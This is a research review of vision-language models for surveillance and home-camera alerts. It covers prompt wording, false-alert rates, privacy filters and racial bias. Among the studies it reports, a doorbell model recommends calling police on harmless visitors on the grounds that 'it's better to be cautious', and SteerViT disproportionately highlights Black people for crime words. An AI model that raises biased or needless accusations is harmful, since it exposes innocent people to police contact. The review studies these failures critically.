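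Written descriptions have improved on at least one measure. Another language model checked the free-text answers and flagged 2.5% of GPT-5.2's legal answers as biased, compared with 25.4% for CogVLM, an older open model. An automatic judge can miss subtle stereotypes, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) similarly found small and mixed effects when a written emergency call described the suspect as a Black man. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect on urgency, and the other two showed effects in opposite directions.

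*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for SteerViT, an image model that highlights the part of a picture matching a written phrase. The researchers gave it pictures of groups of people and phrases such as "the thief", although nothing in the pictures indicated a thief. On Fraser and Kiritchenko's matched images, the model highlighted the Black person 5 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation names. On real photographs, the difference was 2.6 points.

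SteerViT cannot report that nobody in a picture matches a search. Its highlighting always adds up to 100% across the picture, so a search for a criminal must highlight someone. Azizi and colleagues added an option to abstain and trained the model to treat matched people equally. On another set of matched pictures, these changes cut the difference from 9.2 points to 1.4. Four other models showed essentially no racial difference for crime words, so the fault isn't common to all such software. But a camera owner who searches recordings for "the suspicious person" needs a system that can return no result.

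### What home cameras do now

Home-camera companies have added written descriptions of events to their alerts. Ring's alerts can now describe "A person walking down the deck stairs" or two dogs sniffing a carpet (CNY News, *Ring Cameras Now Describe What They See, Not Just That Motion Happened*). Amazon introduced written alerts in Japan in August 2026, along with a feature that groups repeated ones (ケータイ Watch, *Ring、アプリを開かずに文章で確認できるAI要約機能*, 2026). Apple has also added more descriptive alerts to its home-camera service, and Prospero (2026) compares them with Ring's and Google's in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*.

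These examples describe a visible act and leave the decision to the householder, which is a better design than asking a model whether to call the police. The wording still matters, since "a person standing by the door" and "a person lurking by the door" could describe the same video. Arlo, another camera company, goes further with a feature that recognises break-ins, according to Morgan (2026), in *Arlo’s new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*. Calling an event a break-in asserts that the person had no right to enter. But a householder who reads "a person is climbing through the kitchen window" may know from the description that it is their daughter, who has forgotten her keys.

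## Vision-language models tested on surveillance footage

A vision-language model can describe home-camera footage, and it can also replace a detector entirely. The software picks frames from the footage and sends them to the model with a written definition of what counts as an event. The model outputs yes or no, and a yes triggers an alert. Developers don't have to collect training footage, and they can sometimes add a new event by writing a single sentence.

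### The definition as a threshold

A trained detector produces a score, and someone then chooses the threshold. A model that answers only yes or no gives the operator no score to which a threshold can be applied, so the wording of the prompt, the written instruction, partly determines how strict the model is. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes two prompts that differ in this respect. One tells the model to apply its own knowledge of what is deviant. The other allows a yes only for a "clearly visible" act observed "with high confidence". The second is stricter, although neither specifies a numerical threshold.

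A definition can also leave the hardest judgement to the model. The prompt in *MoG-VLM* (2026) lists "inappropriate running" as an anomaly but doesn't specify which running is inappropriate. Benschop and colleagues defined shoplifting as "theft from a store without force or threat", which doesn't help a model decide whether an act is theft.

*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) uses a more careful prompt, which lists visible actions, such as putting items into a pocket or tucking them under clothing, instead of asking whether a person is stealing. This wording suits video better, but a customer who fills a reusable bag before paying still fits the description.

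A prompt is harder to adjust than a numerical threshold. Lowering a threshold only adds alerts, but rewording a prompt may add some and remove others, so the operator has to test the system again after every change.

### Naming the events

Yao and colleagues measured how much prompt wording matters. They cut the test videos of two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model. They tried 13 prompts, one written by a person and 12 by other language models. Each prompt had a general version, which described an anomaly as something unusual or unsafe, and a version that also listed the dataset's event types.

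The comparison uses the F1 score, which weights recall and precision equally and stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 100% precision and 4.5% recall has an F1 of only 0.09, although the average of the two is 0.52.

| Dataset and clip length | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3 seconds | Medium length, general | 100% | 4% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 seconds | Medium length, with event types | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |
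| ShanghaiTech, 3 seconds | Long, with event types | 90% | 9% | 0.16 |
| CHAD, 2 seconds | Long, general | 93% | 2% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2 seconds | Long, with event types | 90% | 34% | 0.48 |

The second and fifth rows show the best results on each dataset. With the general prompts, the model's recall never exceeded 18% on either dataset.

The second and third rows use the same model, clips and event list, but the model found six times as many anomalies with the shorter instruction, with some loss of precision. Lowering a threshold has much the same effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that too much detail distracts the model. The long prompts also tend to contain more text about what to treat as normal, which may make the model less likely to raise an alert.

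Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the events but lacks the confidence to report them. However, some of the improvement from listing the event types probably comes from telling the model what the dataset's creators consider abnormal. In standard test footage, for example, a bicycle on a walkway counts as an anomaly, and a model that hasn't been given this rule has no basis for flagging a cyclist.

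The researchers kept the clips short so that a live system could raise an alert as soon as the first punch is thrown. But a one-second clip of someone running doesn't show whether they are running for a bus or fleeing a fight. A clip was labeled anomalous if even one frame was anomalous, so it may also contain very little of the event. On ShanghaiTech, the best prompt's F1 rose from 0.49 with one-second clips to 0.64 with three-second clips. On CHAD, longer clips made little consistent difference. Even three seconds is too short to show who brought a bag into a room.

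Even the model with the best result would be hard to use in a control room. If 40% of the ShanghaiTech clips were anomalous, for example, a model with 81% precision and 53% recall would flag about 8% of harmless clips. An uneventful camera produces 1,200 three-second clips an hour, so the model would raise almost 100 false alerts an hour.

### Example pictures and blurred faces

Benschop and colleagues tested four small open models on UCF-Crime, a collection of web videos with 13 anomaly classes. Each model wrote a short description of the footage, and a separate language program chose the class that best matched the description. With written definitions of the 13 classes and of normal activity, accuracy ranged from 27% to 35%. The best network that Sultani and colleagues tried in 2018 reached 28.4% on a different split of the videos. The newer test was also more lenient, because it counted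 a video as correct if the answer was right for any part of it.

The researchers then added four captioned example pictures to the prompt, showing a shooting, a car crash, a fight and a theft. For Gemma-3, a Google model, the false positive rate (the share of normal footage classed as a crime or accident) rose from 22% to 69%, and accuracy fell from 34% to 30%. For NVILA, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 18%, but accuracy also rose, from 27% to 45%. The other two models produced fewer false positives. The same examples can therefore increase one model's false positives and reduce another's, so an operator who switches models can't assume that an old prompt will still work.

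One caption labels a person breaking into a car as "Stealing", which the prompt defines as theft without direct confrontation. But "Burglary", defined as unauthorised intrusion to commit theft, fits at least as well.

The models did much better on RWF-2000, a set of real videos that show either a fight or normal activity, with accuracy of 82% to 86%. A fight is more visible than a theft, and there were only two answers to choose from. Benschop and colleagues used this set to test privacy filters that hide people's identities before the model processes the video. One filter blurs faces, and the others replace either the face or the whole body with a computer-generated one. The table shows the share of normal videos that each model classed as fights.

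| Model | No filter | Blurred faces | Generated faces | Generated bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| NVILA | 14.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.5% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 35.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every filter reduced accuracy for every model, and blurring faces made all four more likely to report a fight where there was none. Blurring hides smiles and relaxed expressions that may help a model tell horseplay from violence. Generated bodies reduced accuracy the most for three of the four models, because the generator draws the same person slightly differently from frame to frame, which distorts their movement. Each test ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

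Hiding people's faces from the software to protect their privacy could therefore lead to more false accusations. An operator could avoid this by analysing the original video and blurring only the pictures that staff see, but the software would still process everyone's face.

### Reasoning that looks for a crime

Other researchers have also found that models tend to interpret events as normal. *FineVAU* (2026) gives the example of a model describing a fight as a conversation, and reports that models correctly identified only 12.2% of the events in anomalous videos on average. It attributes this to their training videos, which are mostly sharp and uncluttered, unlike security footage. Models can also make the opposite mistake: in *An Analysis Focused on Womens Safety* (2026), one model wrongly reported that a man was holding a gun, and another that he was holding a stick.

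In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' tendency to judge footage normal by biasing the model's reasoning towards crime. In their system, a vision-language model (the "witness") answers questions about the video written by a text-only model (the "detective"), and a "supervisor" decides which line of enquiry to follow. After this neutral exploration, the system asks the witness a fixed set of crime-oriented questions, and the supervisor gives a verdict.

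The best version raised the F1 score for detecting anomalies on UCF-Crime from 40.3% to 52.1%, but its score for naming the type of crime fell from 48.3% to 42.7%. On a second set of clearer videos, detection rose from 78.9% to 87.8% and naming from 48.1% to 51.9%. The footage affected detection more than the reasoning did, since the unmodified model's detection score was almost twice as high on the clearer set, although the two sets contain different videos.

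The crime-oriented questions may not explain much of the result on UCF-Crime either. An existing method that reasons in separate layers, without any deliberate bias towards crime, scored 51.7%, only 0.4 points lower. It was much worse at naming the crime, at 29.3%.

Domingos and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, so their results don't show how many more innocent people the system would accuse. F1 can't fill the gap, because two very different detectors could both score 52% on the usual UCF-Crime test set:

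| Invented detector | Anomalous videos flagged | Normal videos flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 of 140 | 2 of 150 | 52% |
| Suspicious | 90 of 140 | 116 of 150 | 52% |

If the researchers used this test set and calculated F1 for the anomalous videos, software that flagged all 290 videos would score 65%, more than the best version in the study. F1 can therefore rise even when the software makes far more false accusations. Asking a model crime-oriented questions about ambiguous footage is also risky, because the questions may lead it to describe an ordinary phone as a hidden object.

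### Time, objects and surroundings

Kim and colleagues took a more neutral approach. Their system examines each video in three ways and gives each one a vote:

- The time branch writes captions for frames, groups similar ones and summarises how the scene changes.
- The object branch draws coloured boxes around people and things and tracks them from frame to frame.
- The surroundings branch describes the place, the time of day and what normally happens there.

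When the same vision-language model only judged sampled frames from each UCF-Crime video, it found 72 of the 140 anomalous videos with no false alerts. When a vote from any one of the three branches was enough to trigger an alert, the system found 97 but also flagged about 7 of the 150 normal videos. Recall rose from 51% to 69%, while precision fell from 100% to 93%. Requiring all three votes reduced recall to 43%.

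The number of votes is a threshold that an operator can understand and change without rewriting a prompt. It also allowed Kim and colleagues to report the increase in false alerts alongside the gain in recall.

Most of the improvement came from a few classes. The system found 10 of the 13 burglary videos instead of 3, and 9 of the 21 shoplifting videos instead of 4. It found neither of the two abuse videos.

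The branches helped in different ways. In one video of a subway station, the simpler method identified only an ordinary public space, while the time branch detected a fight, a person running away and others helping someone who had fallen. In a shop, the object branch detected a theft from a shelf. The surroundings branch corrected a false alert in a video of a car park at night, where the picture had suddenly brightened. But such corrections don't work under the one-vote rule, because one branch's "normal" vote can't cancel another branch's alert.

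All three branches missed one event because it happened between the sampled frames. With 32 frames from a four-minute video, the model receives one frame every 7.5 seconds. A shoplifting gesture that lasts 1.5 seconds would appear in a sampled frame only about 20% of the time, and better reasoning can't recover gestures that fall between frames.

Yagersew had a similar problem when testing a newer model, Qwen3.6-Plus, on 169 clips staged in a controlled shop setting. Given five frames from each clip, the model detected 51 of 86 thefts and flagged 6 of 83 normal clips, for a precision of 89.5%. Yagersew, who built the system, attributes the missed thefts to the gaps between frames. In a shop, software that needs less computing power would first detect someone lingering near goods or moving a hand towards their body, then send the model frames from the previous few seconds. That should improve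 recall, but Yagersew has not yet tested it in a real shop. Precision would be much lower there because thefts are far rarer than in the test, where about half of the clips showed one.

### Searching for evidence after a crime

An investigator with hours of recordings has an easier task than a live operator, because someone has usually reported what happened. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such investigators. The system takes one frame per second and asks a model a yes-or-no question about a particular crime, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It saves the most confident positive answers, with their times in the video, for a person to review.

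The researchers tested four open models of about the same size on UCF-Crime. To check the models' answers, they went through 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand and marked those in which the crime was recognisable. They also asked the models the same questions about 50 normal videos.

| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames in crime videos that it flagged | Frames in normal videos that it flagged |
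|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

All four models received the same questions, yet one missed most of the crime and another flagged crime almost everywhere. A tendency to answer "normal" therefore depends on the model and prompt, and is not general to vision-language models. InstructBLIP's high recall is of little use, because it was only 1.2 times as likely to answer yes for a frame showing the crime as for another frame from a crime video. For Qwen2.5-VL, the ratio was 3.9.

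Finding a quarter of the relevant frames may be enough for an investigator, because a 20-second fight produces 20 frames and one correct match leads to the right part of the recording. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87% of the fighting videos but only 23% of the shooting videos, so someone looking for a shooting would still have to watch the recording. The difference may be because a gun is small and a shot is over quickly.

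Cavasin and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-VL reduced review time by more than 85%. But this figure compares the computer's processing time with the length of the videos. It leaves out the time a person spends checking the flagged frames and the time spent searching again when the model misses the event.

The wording of the question affected the answers here too. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, it answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames, and the system counted these answers as no alert. Investigators might do better to keep such frames in a separate group than to discard them.

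### How far the tests lag behind

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a lightweight version of a model that Google has since replaced more than once. Most of the open models have 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two of the four in the VESSI study date from 2023. There appear to be no published surveillance tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

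The closest substitute is *Thinking with Cameras* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer but lightweight commercial models. The researchers collected 14,133 surveillance videos and asked models to sort 1,000 of them into ten event categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 59.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 57.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. A small open model scored 46.0%, and rose to 75.6% after the researchers trained it on other videos from the collection and on following objects with a virtual camera. The test measures how well models name events, so it gives little indication of how often they would raise an alert over an ordinary day.

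A test of general vision suggests that even strong models make basic mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions about still images that people find easy to answer, excluding those that models already answered reliably. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries, but only 27.5% of those about counting. These figures are not error rates for security footage, because the test used still images and was designed to be difficult for models. However, counting matters for crowd alerts, and a live system can't choose the best of three answers.

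The older results are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can recognize, but better evidence of the problems caused by short clips, missed frames and vague definitions, which a stronger model can't fully overcome.

### Missing crimes and calling the police

The models in most of these tests missed crimes, while those in the doorbell study often recommended calling the police about harmless visitors. The doorbell study contains both patterns. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Gemini never reported that a crime was happening, but it often recommended calling the police about the same clips. The model and the footage were the same, so the difference must come from the question it was asked.

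How likely a crime must be before a model should answer yes depends on the question. Suppose a model's answers correspond to a 30% chance that a visitor is a thief. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the model should answer yes to "Is there a crime?" only when the chance is above 50%. If missing a crime is nine times as bad as a needless call, it should answer yes to "Should the police be called?" when the chance is above 10%. A prompt that demands "high confidence" might raise the threshold to 80%. At 30%, the model should therefore answer yes only when asked whether to call the police.

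The wording can imply these harms without stating them. In one response about doorbell footage, GPT-4 justified calling the police by saying that "it's better to be cautious". Several of Yao and colleagues' prompts instead discouraged alarms by telling the model to treat routine activity as normal, without mentioning any harm from missing an event.

The footage also differs. The doorbell clips show one person near a home, the prompt calls that person "unfamiliar", and many owners shared the clips because something had worried them, so there is more reason for suspicion. Yao and colleagues used surveillance clips that last a few seconds and often show people at a distance, which gives a model less evidence of any kind.

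Some of the doorbell models barely distinguished crimes from harmless visits, so the different consequences of each kind of mistake can't explain all the errors. The studies also used different models, and a purely factual question can produce many false alerts too, as it did with InstructBLIP. A direct test would put both questions to one current model about the same clips, state in the prompt how harmful each kind of mistake is, and count the crimes it missed and the harmless people it reported.
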